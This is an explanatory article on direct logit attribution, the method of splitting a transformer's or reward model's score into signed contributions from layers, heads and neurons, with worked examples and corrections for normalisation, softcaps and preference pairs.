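# Splitting a neural network's score into positive and negative contributions from each layer

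## What does it mean to split a network's score into layer contributions?

Splitting a score into layer contributions means explaining one output number of a neural network by writing it as a sum, with one signed term for each layer or part of a layer. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine learning research that studies a network's weights and internal activity to work out what it computes. It applies to any network whose layers all add their results to one shared vector and whose output is a weighted sum of that vector's entries. Transformers, the architecture behind nearly all large language models, have this form. In a language model, the number is usually a logit, the raw value for one possible next token before a softmax function turns all such values into probabilities, and the method is then called direct logit attribution. In a reward model, the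 number is a rating of a whole response. Here, "score" means either number, always before any final softmax or sigmoid.

### The running vector inside a transformer

A transformer first cuts its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called an embedding. These vectors have hundreds of entries in small models and thousands or more in large ones. They then pass through a stack of layers, each with two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information from earlier token positions to later ones, and the MLP sublayer (multilayer perceptron, a small network with a nonlinear function in the middle) processes each position separately. Each sublayer computes a new vector of the same length as the one it receives and adds the two together. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) called this running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical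 Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, it equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

For a model with $L$ layers, the vector at the last token position therefore ends up as

$$h_{\text{final}} = e + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (a_\ell + m_\ell),$$

where $e$ is the embedding, $a_\ell$ the output of the attention sublayer in layer $\ell$, and $m_\ell$ the output of the MLP sublayer. A linear output head turns this vector into a score by multiplying it with a fixed weight vector $w$, the score direction, and adding a constant $b$, the bias. Since multiplication distributes over addition, the same score is also

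$$\text{score} = w \cdot e + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (w \cdot a_\ell + w \cdot m_\ell) + b.$$

Each product in the second formula is a single number, positive or negative, that gives one component's contribution to the score. A component is anything that adds a vector to the stream. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so its score is the sum of 193 contributions (two from each layer and one from the embedding) and a bias.

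The score can be split further, into contributions from individual attention heads and MLP neurons. An attention sublayer consists of several heads that run in parallel. The usual description concatenates their outputs and multiplies the result by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this is equivalent to cutting the matrix into one block per head and having each head add its own vector. *The Additivity of the Residual Stream* (Iyer, 2026) works through the same algebra for MLP neurons. Each neuron's activation multiplies its own row of the sublayer's output matrix, so each neuron also adds its own vector. The sublayers' bias vectors remain as small, separate terms.

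All the vectors in the sum are at the last token position, so earlier words affect the score only through the information that attention heads move there. A large contribution from a head therefore does not show which components, at which earlier words, produced that information.

### A sum with three terms

Take a network with one layer, a residual stream of two entries, a score direction $w = (2, -1)$ and no bias.

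| Component | Vector it adds | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 1) | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Attention sublayer | (2, 0.5) | 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 |
| MLP sublayer | (−0.5, 1) | −1 − 1 = −2 |
| Total | (2.5, 2.5) | 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 |

Adding the three vectors and multiplying once gives the same score, 2.5, as multiplying each vector separately and adding the products. The MLP sublayer's contribution is negative because the vector it adds points away from the score direction, which lowers the running total from 4.5 to 2.5.

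This equality follows from the distributive law and holds for any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network. Checking that the terms add up to the score is a good way to test the code that computed them, but it provides no evidence that the individual terms mean anything.

The table also doesn't show what the score would be without the attention sublayer. Removing that sublayer can change what the MLP sublayer adds, because the MLP sublayer computes its vector from a stream that already contains the attention output. If the MLP sublayer still added the same vector, the score would fall by 3.5 to −1. But suppose its −2 was a correction to what the attention sublayer had added, and disappears along with it. The score would then be 1, so removing the attention sublayer would lower it by 1.5, less than half of that sublayer's contribution.

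Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, puts the distinction into one equation. If $a$ is the output of an attention head and $R(a)$ stands for what the later parts of the network compute, then

$$\text{logits} = W_U a + W_U R(a),$$

where $W_U$ is the output matrix that holds one score direction per token. The first term is the head's direct effect and the second its indirect effect. A contribution measures only the first; to find the second, one has to change the head's output and run the rest of the network again. Iyer's way of putting it is that components write to the stream additively but do not read from it linearly. Between the stream and whatever a component adds to it stand a normalisation step, the softmax inside attention and the nonlinear function inside the MLP. So one can take the sum apart after a run, when every vector has its final value, but the parts did not come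 about independently of each other.

### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

The toy network leaves out normalisation, which real transformers use to keep the size of their internal vectors under control during training. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the version called LayerNorm. For a vector $x$ with $d$ entries it is

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{s} + \beta, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(x_i - \mu)^2 + \epsilon}.$$

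Here $\mu$ is the mean of the entries, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are vectors of learned gains and biases, and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The constant $\epsilon$, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts at about 0.00001, only prevents division by zero. LayerNorm computes the normalisation scale $s$ from the same vector it divides, so two inputs generally get different scales. Batch normalisation, an older technique, instead estimates its scale from many training examples and keeps it fixed when the finished model runs.

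Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that subtracting the mean did little of the useful work and dropped it. Their RMSNorm is

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}x_i^2}.$$

When the entries of $x$ average zero, the two formulas give the same result, apart from LayerNorm's bias and the tiny $\epsilon$. Zhang and Sennrich found that RMSNorm performed comparably to LayerNorm across several tasks, with running times 7 to 64 per cent shorter. The Llama, Mistral and Qwen families of language models all use RMSNorm.

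Apart from the effect of $\epsilon$, the overall length of the input doesn't change either function's output, because doubling every entry of the stream also doubles $s$. In the toy network, RMSNorm with all gains at 1 would divide the final vector (2.5, 2.5) by 2.5, and the score would drop from 2.5 to 1. All three components affect that divisor, which is the first difficulty with using a simple sum.

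How much trouble normalisation causes depends on where it sits. The original transformer normalised the stream itself after every addition, so each new layer rescaled everything that earlier layers had put there, and the final vector was no longer a plain sum of component outputs. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, studied the pre-norm design, which has since largely replaced the original. In this design, each sublayer normalises its own copy of the stream, computes its output from that copy, and adds the output to the unnormalised stream. One last normalisation follows the final layer, right before the output head. Their reasons concerned training: in the original design, gradients near the output are large at the start, so training has to begin with a very small learning rate, and pre-norm models could do without this warm-up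 stage. The residual stream of a pre-norm model is also an exact sum, a by-product that is very convenient for interpretability.

*Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) calls pre-norm the default in modern language models. *LayerRoPE* (2026), which compares the learned gains of many open models, groups the models by where they place normalization and finds two other designs in use.

| Design | Update of the stream $x$ by a sublayer $F$ | Is the stream a plain sum? | Examples |
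|---|---|---|---|
| Original post-norm | Norm(x + F(x)) | No | The 2017 transformer, BERT |
| Pre-norm | x + F(Norm(x)) | Yes | Mistral 7B, LLaMA-3 8B, GPT-OSS 20B |
| Norm on input and output | x + Norm(F(Norm(x))) | Yes | Gemma 2 9B, GLM-4 9B |
| Norm on output only | x + Norm(F(x)) | Yes | OLMo 2 7B and 13B |

The split still works for the last two designs as long as we take a component's output to be the vector after its own normalisation, since this is the vector that enters the stream.

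### Reward models

The output head of an ordinary language model is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, often 50,000 or more. Each row is the score direction for its token. To make a reward model, developers replace this matrix with a single weight vector $w_r$. The network then takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, the reward $r$, at the final token.

The training data are preference pairs: two responses to the same prompt, with a label from a human or an AI system saying which is better. Training uses the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, in which

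$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \text{sigmoid}(r_A - r_B), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

If the label favours A, the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Equal rewards give A a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 points gives it about 88 per cent. The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. Adding 10 to every reward would not change any predicted preference, so a reward of zero has no meaning of its own. For the same reason, people often split the difference $r_A - r_B$ component by component instead of splitting a single reward, and the bias of the head then cancels.

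Developers build reward models to train other models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model (called the policy) writes responses, the reward model rates them, and training shifts the policy towards responses that get high ratings. Nadaf (2026) argues in *reward-lens* that this makes the reward model the most safety-critical part of the procedure, because a policy inherits its wrong preferences "exactly, often amplified". Preferences can't be both inherited exactly and amplified, and how much a policy exploits an error depends on how hard and how long developers train it. But the argument is broadly sound. If a reward model gives extra points for length, confident formatting or agreeing with the user, training rewards the policy for supplying them.

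Researchers have documented biases of this sort by testing reward models on benchmarks of preference pairs. These tests can show that a model favours longer answers on the pairs tested, but not which part of the network is responsible or whether that part also does something useful. Splitting the score into layer contributions might help answer those questions. In some ways, the method suits reward models better than language models. There is one score to explain instead of tens of thousands of logits, the score direction comes with the model, and the training data already consist of the paired comparisons that interpretability researchers otherwise have to construct by hand. Some reward models, however, have no single score direction $w_r$. ArmoRM, one of the two that Nadaf examines, rates responses on 19 objectives and weights them differently depending on the prompt.

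### From the logit lens to reward models

The method grew out of the logit lens, which the LessWrong user nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The logit lens applies the output head to the residual stream partway through the network, skipping the remaining layers, to give a provisional prediction at every depth. Elhage and colleagues used the same linear structure a year later but doubted that the stream was the right thing to study. They reasoned that because the stream is a sum, one could just as well multiply each part by the output weights separately and see how it affects the logits. In the toy network, the logit lens would give the running totals 1, 4.5 and 2.5, and the contributions are the differences between successive totals.

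Their own models were transformers with at most two layers and no MLP sublayers, only attention. They also left biases and LayerNorm out of the main analysis, which made the sum as simple as possible. Within those limits, they could trace individual heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the logit of the token that followed it. They displayed the size of that increase for each token and called it the "logit effect".

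The software built on these ideas was written for networks whose final layer maps to a vocabulary, and for several years almost nobody applied it to reward models. Nadaf's library, *reward-lens*, replaces the vocabulary matrix with $w_r$ and computes the same sum for a reward. Nadaf tried it on two open reward models with 8 billion parameters each. The main result was that, on the few preference pairs tested, the size of a component's contribution did not predict how much the reward changed when Nadaf replaced that component's output.

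## How are the contributions computed in a transformer?

The final normalisation, right before the output head, divides the stream by a scale $s$ that depends on all the components together. Direct logit attribution treats $s$ as a constant. Researchers run the model once, record $s$, and use that value for every component.

### The formula

Let $c_1, \dots, c_n$ be the vectors that the components add to the stream at the final token, and $h$ their sum. In a model whose last normalisation is an RMSNorm with gain vector $g$, the score is

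$$\text{score} = \frac{w \cdot (g \odot h)}{s} + b, \qquad s = \text{rms}(h).$$

Here rms stands for the root mean square of a vector's entries. Once $s$ is a known number, everything else in the formula is linear in $h$, so we can replace $h$ by the sum of its parts:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{w \cdot (g \odot c_i)}{s} + b.$$

The term with $c_i$ is the contribution of component $i$. Since $w \cdot (g \odot c_i)$ equals $(g \odot w) \cdot c_i$, we can multiply the score direction by the gain once to get $\tilde{w} = g \odot w$, then compute every contribution as $\tilde{w} \cdot c_i / s$.

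Suppose the stream has two entries, all gains are 1, there is no bias, and $w = (2, 1)$. Three components add (2, 1), (−3, 2) and (2, 4). The final vector is (1, 7), and its scale is $\sqrt{(1 + 49)/2} = 5$.

| Component | Vector it adds | Product with $w$ | Contribution (product divided by 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (2, 1) | 5 | 1.0 |
| Attention sublayer | (−3, 2) | −4 | −0.8 |
| MLP sublayer | (2, 4) | 8 | 1.6 |
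| Total | (1, 7) | 9 | 1.8 |

Without the division, the products add up to 9, five times the real score. This mistake is fairly harmless within a single run, because dividing every product by 5 changes neither the signs nor the ranking. It matters when we compare two inputs, because their scales can differ. If another prompt had a scale of 10, a product of 8 would contribute only 0.8 there, compared with 1.6 here.

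We have to normalise every component by the scale of the whole final vector, $s$. If we normalised each of the three vectors by its own scale instead, the terms would be 3.16, −1.57 and 2.53, which sum to 4.12. This would also discard each vector's size, so a component that adds almost nothing could look as important as the largest one. The formula doesn't account for the change in $s$ that removing a component would cause.

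LayerNorm also subtracts the mean. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so we can centre each component separately:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{w \cdot \big(g \odot (c_i - \bar{c}_i)\big)}{s} + w \cdot \beta + b,$$

where $\bar{c}_i$ is the average entry of $c_i$ and $s$ is now the standard deviation of $h$. LayerNorm's own bias $\beta$ appears once for the whole sum, and belongs in the same row as $b$. Adding it to each component would count it $n$ times.

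Centring can change the contributions substantially. With LayerNorm, the vectors in the table would have a scale of 3 and contributions of 0.17, −0.83 and −0.33, for a score of −1. The MLP sublayer's contribution drops from 1.6 to −0.33 because centring removes its mean of 3, which is most of what it adds. The effect looks extreme here because the vectors have only two entries. In a stream with thousands of entries, the mean is only one direction out of thousands, so centring usually removes much less.

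*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) points out that one can build the centring, the gain and the bias into the neighbouring weights before running the model. Only the division by $s$ can't be done until the input is known.

### From one run to a list of contributions

The whole computation needs a single forward pass and no gradients:

1. Run the model on the input and store the embedding and the output of every sublayer. Some models, such as GPT-2, also add a vector that encodes the token's position, which then counts as one more component.
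2. Keep only the vectors at the position of the score. For a next-word logit, this is the last token of the prompt; for a reward, the last token of the response.
3. Store the final normalisation scale $s$ at the same position.
4. Choose the score direction and multiply it by the gain. If the model uses LayerNorm, subtract the average entry from the result, which has the same effect as centring every component.
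5. Multiply each stored vector with this direction and divide by $s$.
6. Put the biases in a row of their own, add everything up, and compare the total with the model's actual score.

Researchers seldom write this code from scratch. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026) reproduces the source code for this computation from a widely used interpretability library. The code stores the scale from the original run and divides every component by it. The stated reason is that the scale belongs to the entire stream at that position. For a reward model, only the score direction in step 4 changes.

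Step 2 is easy to get wrong, and an example in TransformerLens's documentation does so. The example is meant to find the attention sublayer that does most to make a tiny model continue "Why did the chicken cross the" with "road", and it prints layer 3. But the code finds the largest value across all 10 components and all 7 token positions, then treats that value's index in the flattened list as a component number. The index is 5, counting from zero, which actually belongs to the embedding at the sixth token, "cross". The printed answer is therefore unrelated to layer 3, and the value behind it comes from the wrong position.

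Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, used the formula to study why a language model often uses a word after an instruction not to. The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, and the score was the logit of the forbidden word (or its first token, if it had several) at the point where the answer begins. Among prompts where the model would otherwise have given the word with a probability of at least 80 per cent, the last MLP sublayer contributed +12.4 logits on average when the model used the word and +9.7 when it avoided it. The last attention sublayer contributed −0.8 and −1.2, respectively. The average contributions of the MLP therefore differed by 2.7 logits between failures and successes, and those of attention by 0.4. These averages don't establish that the MLP caused the difference, since earlier layers determine its input.

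For a preference pair, we run the procedure once per response and subtract the results. Each response has its own final scale, so component $i$ contributes $\tilde{w} \cdot c_i^A / s_A - \tilde{w} \cdot c_i^B / s_B$ to the difference in reward. Subtracting the vectors first and dividing by one shared scale would give the wrong total unless the two scales were equal.

### Heads, source tokens and neurons

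A sublayer's contribution is often too coarse to be useful. The same formula works for each attention head, and a head's output is itself a sum. For every earlier position $p$, the head computes an attention weight $\alpha_p$, a number between 0 and 1, and all these weights add up to 1. It then adds

$$\sum_{p} \alpha_p \, W_{OV} \, \frac{g' \odot h_p}{s_p}$$

to the stream at the final token. Here $h_p$ is the stream at position $p$ before this layer, $g'$ and $s_p$ are the gain and scale of the sublayer's input normalisation, and the matrix $W_{OV}$ combines the head's two linear maps. Multiplying any single term with $\tilde{w}$ and dividing by $s$ gives the contribution of one source position through one head. The attention weights and the scales $s_p$ keep their observed values, just as $s$ does.

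An MLP sublayer's contribution can be split by neuron. If neuron $j$ has activation $a_j$ and output vector $v_j$, its contribution is $a_j (\tilde{w} \cdot v_j) / s$. The product $\tilde{w} \cdot v_j$ depends only on the model's weights, so it can be computed in advance and reused for every input. This saves a lot of memory because it avoids storing a full vector for each of thousands of neurons.

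When we split the score by head and neuron, we list the sublayers' biases in their own row. We leave that row out when we split by sublayer, because each sublayer's output already includes its biases and the row would count them twice.

Nguyễn (2024), in *Logit Prisms*, combined these splits to trace single predictions through gemma-2b, an 18-layer model from the first Gemma generation. For the prompt "The capital city of France is", the attention sublayer in layer 15 raised the logit of "Paris" far more than those of other capitals. Splitting that sublayer by head and source token showed that most of this increase came from the token "France" through head 6. Nguyễn then split the stream at "France" into what each earlier layer had added there, and the largest part was the word's embedding. A linear map could therefore extract information about the capital from the embedding of "France".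 The same map, applied to the embeddings of other countries, also raised the logits of their capitals, which makes a coincidence less likely.

For the prompt "7+2=", the MLP sublayer in layer 16 contributed much more to the logit of 9 than to the logits of the other digits. Most of its 16,384 neurons were inactive, and no active neuron strongly favoured 9 by itself. One separated odd from even digits, another raised the logit of 7, another lowered it, and some had wave-like patterns over the ten digits. The peak at 9 appears only when we add the neurons' contributions to each digit's logit, so a list of the top neurons could easily mislead.

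*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) introduces ALTI-Logit, a method for computing each input word's contribution. By the middle of the network, the vector at one word's position also contains information that attention has brought in from other words, so that position's contribution doesn't come from that word alone. ALTI-Logit therefore estimates what share of each intermediate vector comes from each input word and divides the vector's contribution accordingly. In the paper's illustration, the vectors at two positions contribute 10 and 4 logits to the next word. If "upon" makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, it receives 5 + 1 = 6 logits.

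Ferrando and colleagues used ALTI-Logit to study how GPT-2 Small continues "A report about the Impressionists". The logit of "has" was 3.1 higher than that of "have", and they traced the difference to "report", the noun that the verb has to agree with. They also computed contributions by neuron, and found one neuron that raised the logits of singular nouns relative to plural ones after "this" or "that" and another that did the reverse after "these" or "those".

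Across several sets of test sentences, their explanations identified the grammatically relevant word more reliably than methods based on gradients or on deleting words. Tracking the mixture helped most when that word was far from the prediction. The shares are estimates, because calculating them requires assuming that each vector is a weighted average of the vectors one layer earlier. The split by source position is exact for a given run.

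### Why the logit lens gives different numbers

Without normalisation, the differences between successive logit lens readings equal the contributions. With normalisation they don't, because the lens applies the final normalisation to each intermediate stream and so computes a fresh scale every time. For the three components with the final vector (1, 7), the results are:

| After adding | Stream | Fresh scale | Lens reading | Change in reading | Contribution |
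|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (2, 1) | 1.581 | 3.162 | 3.162 | 1.0 |
| Attention sublayer | (−1, 3) | 2.236 | 0.447 | −2.715 | −0.8 |
| MLP sublayer | (1, 7) | 5 | 1.800 | 1.353 | 1.6 |

The last two columns both add up to 1.8 but split it very differently. The embedding gets 3.162 in the column of changes in reading and 1.0 in the column of contributions, because the lens divides the embedding by the small scale of the early stream. The attention sublayer matters twice as much as the MLP sublayer when measured by changes in reading, but half as much when measured by contributions.

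A lens reading can change even when a component adds nothing in the score direction. If another sublayer added (−4, 8), its contribution would be zero because its product with $w$ is zero. But the scale would grow from 5 to 10.8, so the reading would fall from 1.8 to 0.83.

One could also use the final scale of 5 for the intermediate streams. The running totals would then be 1.0, 0.2 and 1.8, and their differences would match the contributions. Nguyễn uses such a running total. Its drawback is that 0.2 differs from the lens reading of 0.447, which is the score the model would give if it skipped the MLP sublayer and went straight to the output head. TransformerLens offers both calculations, recomputing the scale for the logit lens and using the stored scale for contributions.

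Rana used both methods on the forbidden words. On prompts where the model avoided the word, the lens gave the word a probability that peaked around layer 25 and then fell. In layer 27, the last one (counting from zero), the two sublayers together contributed about +8.5 logits to that same word on the high-probability prompts. These results are compatible because a word's probability also depends on the logits of competing words, which the same layer may raise by more, and because the lens also computes a fresh scale for each reading. The lens curve shows when the model's provisional answer changes, not how much each sublayer added to the final logit.

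The last lens reading should reproduce the model's real output exactly, and Rana checks this for every prompt. The check follows an error in the first version of the paper, which applied the final normalisation twice at the last layer. The second application multiplies the vector by the learned gains $g$ again. If all gains were 1, it would change nothing apart from a tiny rounding effect.

### Models that normalise a sublayer's output

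The description so far assumes that each head's vector is added to the stream unchanged. OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 instead normalise each sublayer's output before adding it. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on OLMo 2, gives training stability as the reason. Combined with an extra normalisation inside attention, this change lowered a measure of sudden jumps in the gradients from 0.108 to 0.069. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) describes the same arrangement in OLMo-3.

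*Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on that model, specifies RMSNorm for the output normalisation. The first Gemma models, by contrast, normalised only the inputs, according to *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026).

While a split by sublayer can simply use the normalised outputs, splitting by head or neuron needs a correction, which Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, sets out for OLMo. Let the heads' raw outputs $o_1, \dots, o_H$ add up to $o$. The vector that enters the stream is

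$$\frac{\gamma \odot o}{r} = \sum_{k=1}^{H} \frac{\gamma \odot o_k}{r}, \qquad r = \sqrt{\text{mean}(o^2) + \epsilon},$$

where $\gamma$ is the gain of the output normalisation. Each head therefore adds its raw output multiplied by gain over scale, and its contribution to the score is $\tilde{w} \cdot (\gamma \odot o_k) / (r s)$. The scale $r$ must come from the complete sublayer output, including any bias, for the same reason that $s$ must come from the complete stream. If there is a bias, it gets the same factor $\gamma / r$. For MLP neurons, the derivation is identical.

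Leaving out the correction inflated the total about threefold in Reblitz-Richardson's work on OLMo-3, and it can also distort some heads more than others. For example, two heads with raw outputs (8, −2) and (6, 4) add up to (14, 2), so the scale $r$ is 10. If the score direction is again (2, 1), their raw products are 14 and 16, and the second head seems to matter more. But if the gain is (2, 1), the heads actually add (1.6, −0.2) and (1.2, 0.4), and their products are 3.0 and 2.8, so the first head contributes more. Sublayers also have different values of $r$, so uncorrected heads from different layers are on different scales.

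*Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) notes that Gemma 2's RMSNorm multiplies by $1 + \gamma$, so a stored weight of zero means a gain of 1. Using $\gamma$ alone, as in the OLMo formula, would wrongly set such an entry to zero. The paper also derives the split of Gemma 2's attention by head and source token, which needs two normalisation factors: the input normalisation's gain divided by the scale at the source position, and the output normalisation's gain divided by the scale of the full attention output.

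### Stopping before the sigmoid, softmax or cap

The contributions add up to the score only if no nonlinear function is applied afterward. Suppose the score of 1.8 in the (1, 7) example is the difference in reward between two responses. The sigmoid turns it into a preference probability of 0.86. Applying the sigmoid separately to the three contributions of 1.0, −0.8 and 1.6 would give 0.73, 0.31 and 0.83, which add up to 1.87, too large to be a probability.

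The softmax causes another problem, because each probability depends on the logits of all tokens. A component that raises every logit by 5 contributes +5 to each one but doesn't change any probability. *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) removes this shared part by subtracting the vocabulary's average score direction from the target token's. Each contribution then measures how much a component raises the target token's logit relative to the average logit. This centring is separate from LayerNorm's, which subtracts the average of one vector's entries.

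The score can also be the difference between two tokens' logits. This difference is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a contribution of 1 multiplies the ratio by about 2.7. For "John and Mary went to the shops, John gave a bag to", the TransformerLens documentation suggests using the score direction of "Mary" minus that of "John". Contributions to a difference in reward likewise add up in log odds, but not in probabilities.

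Some models cap their final logits. Gemma 2 replaces each final logit $z$ with $30 \tanh(z/30)$, which keeps it between −30 and 30. Two contributions of 20 make a raw logit of 40, which the cap turns into 26.1. Capping each contribution separately would give 17.5 twice, or 35 in total. The score to split is therefore the raw logit, and the reconstruction check has to use it too. The cap can also make linear approximations less accurate. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) used one to predict how far interventions can move a model's output, and the median error was 28 per cent for Gemma 2, against 2.1 to 5.6 per cent for models without a cap. Removing the cap eliminated most of that gap.

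## What does the sign of a contribution mean?

A positive contribution means that a component's vector raises the score, compared with the component adding nothing. A positive contribution to a word's score doesn't mean that the model will produce the word. In Rana's forbidden-word experiment, the last MLP sublayer's average contribution to the word's logit was positive even on prompts where the model avoided the word. The sign also depends on the reference and on how finely we divide the network. Nguyen (2026) makes a similar argument in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* about methods that assign importance to input tokens. Such numbers have no fixed meaning until the researcher states which score they explain, what stays fixed, and which features can receive a share.

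### Logits have no natural zero

Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so a logit of zero has no special meaning. Suppose a component adds 2 to the logit of "Mary", 3 to the logit of "John", and 0.5 on average across the vocabulary. Its contribution to "Mary" is +2 relative to zero, +1.5 relative to the average word, and −1 relative to "John", although the component's output vector is the same in all three cases.

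In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) advise researchers to try several measures and say they trust the difference between two answers' logits the most. Anything a component does equally to both logits cancels out in this difference. In a sentence where John gives something to Mary, a component that raises the logits of all names equally contributes nothing to "Mary" minus "John", which suits the question of how the model picks between the two.

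But the logit difference also doesn't show which of the two answers a component acts on. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical component that lowers the logit of any name that has already appeared twice. It contributes 0 to the logit of "Mary" and −1 to the logit of "John", so it contributes +1 to the difference even though it doesn't promote "Mary". They recommend looking at the individual logits as well, particularly in experiments that alter the network, because almost any damage can lower the logit of a confident wrong answer and so increase the difference.

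*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) looks for components that favour long-term or short-term options. It uses raw logits because they can separate a component that promotes one option from a component that inhibits the other. It also averages over both ways of assigning the labels A and B to the options, so that a component's bias towards one letter isn't mistaken for a preference about time. Raw logits still have an arbitrary zero, so a sensible compromise is to measure each answer's logit relative to the vocabulary average. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) notes that some components demote an answer by giving it a lower logit than average. This is easy to miss in probabilities, where an average word and a demoted word are both close to zero.

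### Rewards have a separate zero for every prompt

A reward model has only one output, so there is no vocabulary to average over. Its training loss also leaves more freedom than a single arbitrary constant. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, show that one can add a different constant for each prompt without changing the Bradley-Terry loss. If $c(x)$ is any function of the prompt $x$ alone, then

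$$[r(x, A) + c(x)] - [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) - r(x, B).$$

So a component could contribute +3 to every response about cooking and −3 to every response about tax law, and the loss would be the same as if it contributed nothing to either. If a component contributes +3 to a single response, we can't tell from the loss how much of that is specific to the response and how much is an offset for the prompt. More data of the same kind doesn't help us separate the two. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that with enough comparisons the estimates approach the true reward only up to an additive constant.

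Developers sometimes choose which score counts as zero. OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes shifting the reward model's bias so that answers written by human labellers scored 0 on average before reinforcement learning began. A positive reward then meant that an answer scored higher than the labellers' average. The shift changed the sign of some rewards, but not of any component's contribution, because only the bias changed.

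Real reward models have large offsets between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how much of the variation in scores lies between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. On the validation set of HelpSteer2, a collection of responses with human ratings, the share was 0.34 to 0.64 for six reward models, including both models that Nadaf examined, and about zero for the human ratings. The training loss penalises arbitrary offsets for the three models that learned from ratings of single responses, including ArmoRM, but not for the three that learned from pairs.

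On the older HelpSteer data, the offsets evidently contained some information about which prompts had good responses. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used each of six models to pick the best 30 per cent of responses across all prompts, then picked again after subtracting each prompt's average score on a separate set of reference responses. The average helpfulness of the chosen responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. A positive contribution to a single response's score may therefore mean something, but the pairwise loss doesn't determine what.

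The same subtraction works for contributions. One can sample a dozen responses to a prompt, average each component's contribution over them, and subtract that average from the component's contribution to the response of interest. The sign then shows whether the component contributes more to this response's score than to a typical response's. What counts as typical depends on the model that wrote the samples. In *Poolwise*, changing that model changed how much the subtraction reduced helpfulness.

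### The difference between two responses

Preference pairs already supply a reference, namely the other response to the same prompt. With each response's own scale, component $i$'s contribution to the difference in reward is

$$\frac{\tilde{w} \cdot c_i^A}{s_A} - \frac{\tilde{w} \cdot c_i^B}{s_B}.$$

A positive value means the component pushes the model's predicted preference towards A. If the label favours A, the component also pushes towards the labelled answer, though not necessarily for a good reason. For example, a component that simply counts words gets a positive value whenever the labelled answer is longer.

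The two scales can make a component's contributions to the two responses differ even when the component adds the same vector to both. For example, if both responses end with the same closing token, the embedding adds the same vector at that position (in models that add no position vector). Suppose that vector's dot product with the score direction $(2, 1)$ is 4, and the only other component is one MLP sublayer.

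| Component | Vector for A | Vector for B | Contribution to A | Contribution to B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 4/5 = 0.8 | 4/4 = 1.0 | −0.2 |
| MLP sublayer | (0, 5) | (3, 2) | 5/5 = 1.0 | 8/4 = 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Total | (1, 7) | (4, 4) | 1.8 | 3.0 | −1.2 |

The embedding can't distinguish the two responses, but its contribution of −0.2 makes it seem to count against A. The contribution is negative because the MLP sublayer makes the final vector longer for A, which shrinks everything else in the sum. A contribution's sign can even be the opposite of the component's effect. With the same two scales, a component whose products were 4.4 for A and 4 for B would add more in the score direction for A but get 0.88 − 1.0 = −0.12.

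We can separate the two causes. Writing $p_A$ and $p_B$ for a component's products with the score direction,

$$\frac{p_A}{s_A} - \frac{p_B}{s_B} = (p_A - p_B)\,\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{s_A} + \frac{1}{s_B}\right) + \frac{p_A + p_B}{2}\left(\frac{1}{s_A} - \frac{1}{s_B}\right).$$

The first term is zero if the component treats both responses alike, and the second is zero if the scales are equal. In the table, the embedding's −0.2 is entirely in the second term. The MLP sublayer's −1.0 splits into −0.675 in the first term and −0.325 in the second. Over the whole network, the vectors account for −0.675 of the gap in reward and the scales for −0.525, so a reader who attributed every difference to the vectors would misinterpret almost half of the gap.

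Nadaf's equations for reward models absorb the final normalisation into the score direction and show no scale for either response. This works for the gain, but not for a scale that changes from one response to the next. Taken literally, the equations would give the embedding a difference of 0, which is arguably the more sensible answer. They would also give the MLP sublayer a difference of −3 and make the total −3 instead of −1.2.

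### Positive and negative totals depend on the division

Suppose an MLP sublayer has two active neurons, one contributing +5 and the other −4. At the level of sublayers, all we see is +1. If the attention sublayer in the same layer contributes −2, there are three ways to report what the layer does:

| Division | Contributions | Positive total | Negative total | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention sublayer and single neurons | −2, +5, −4 | 5 | −6 | −1 |
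| Two sublayers | −2, +1 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| One layer | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

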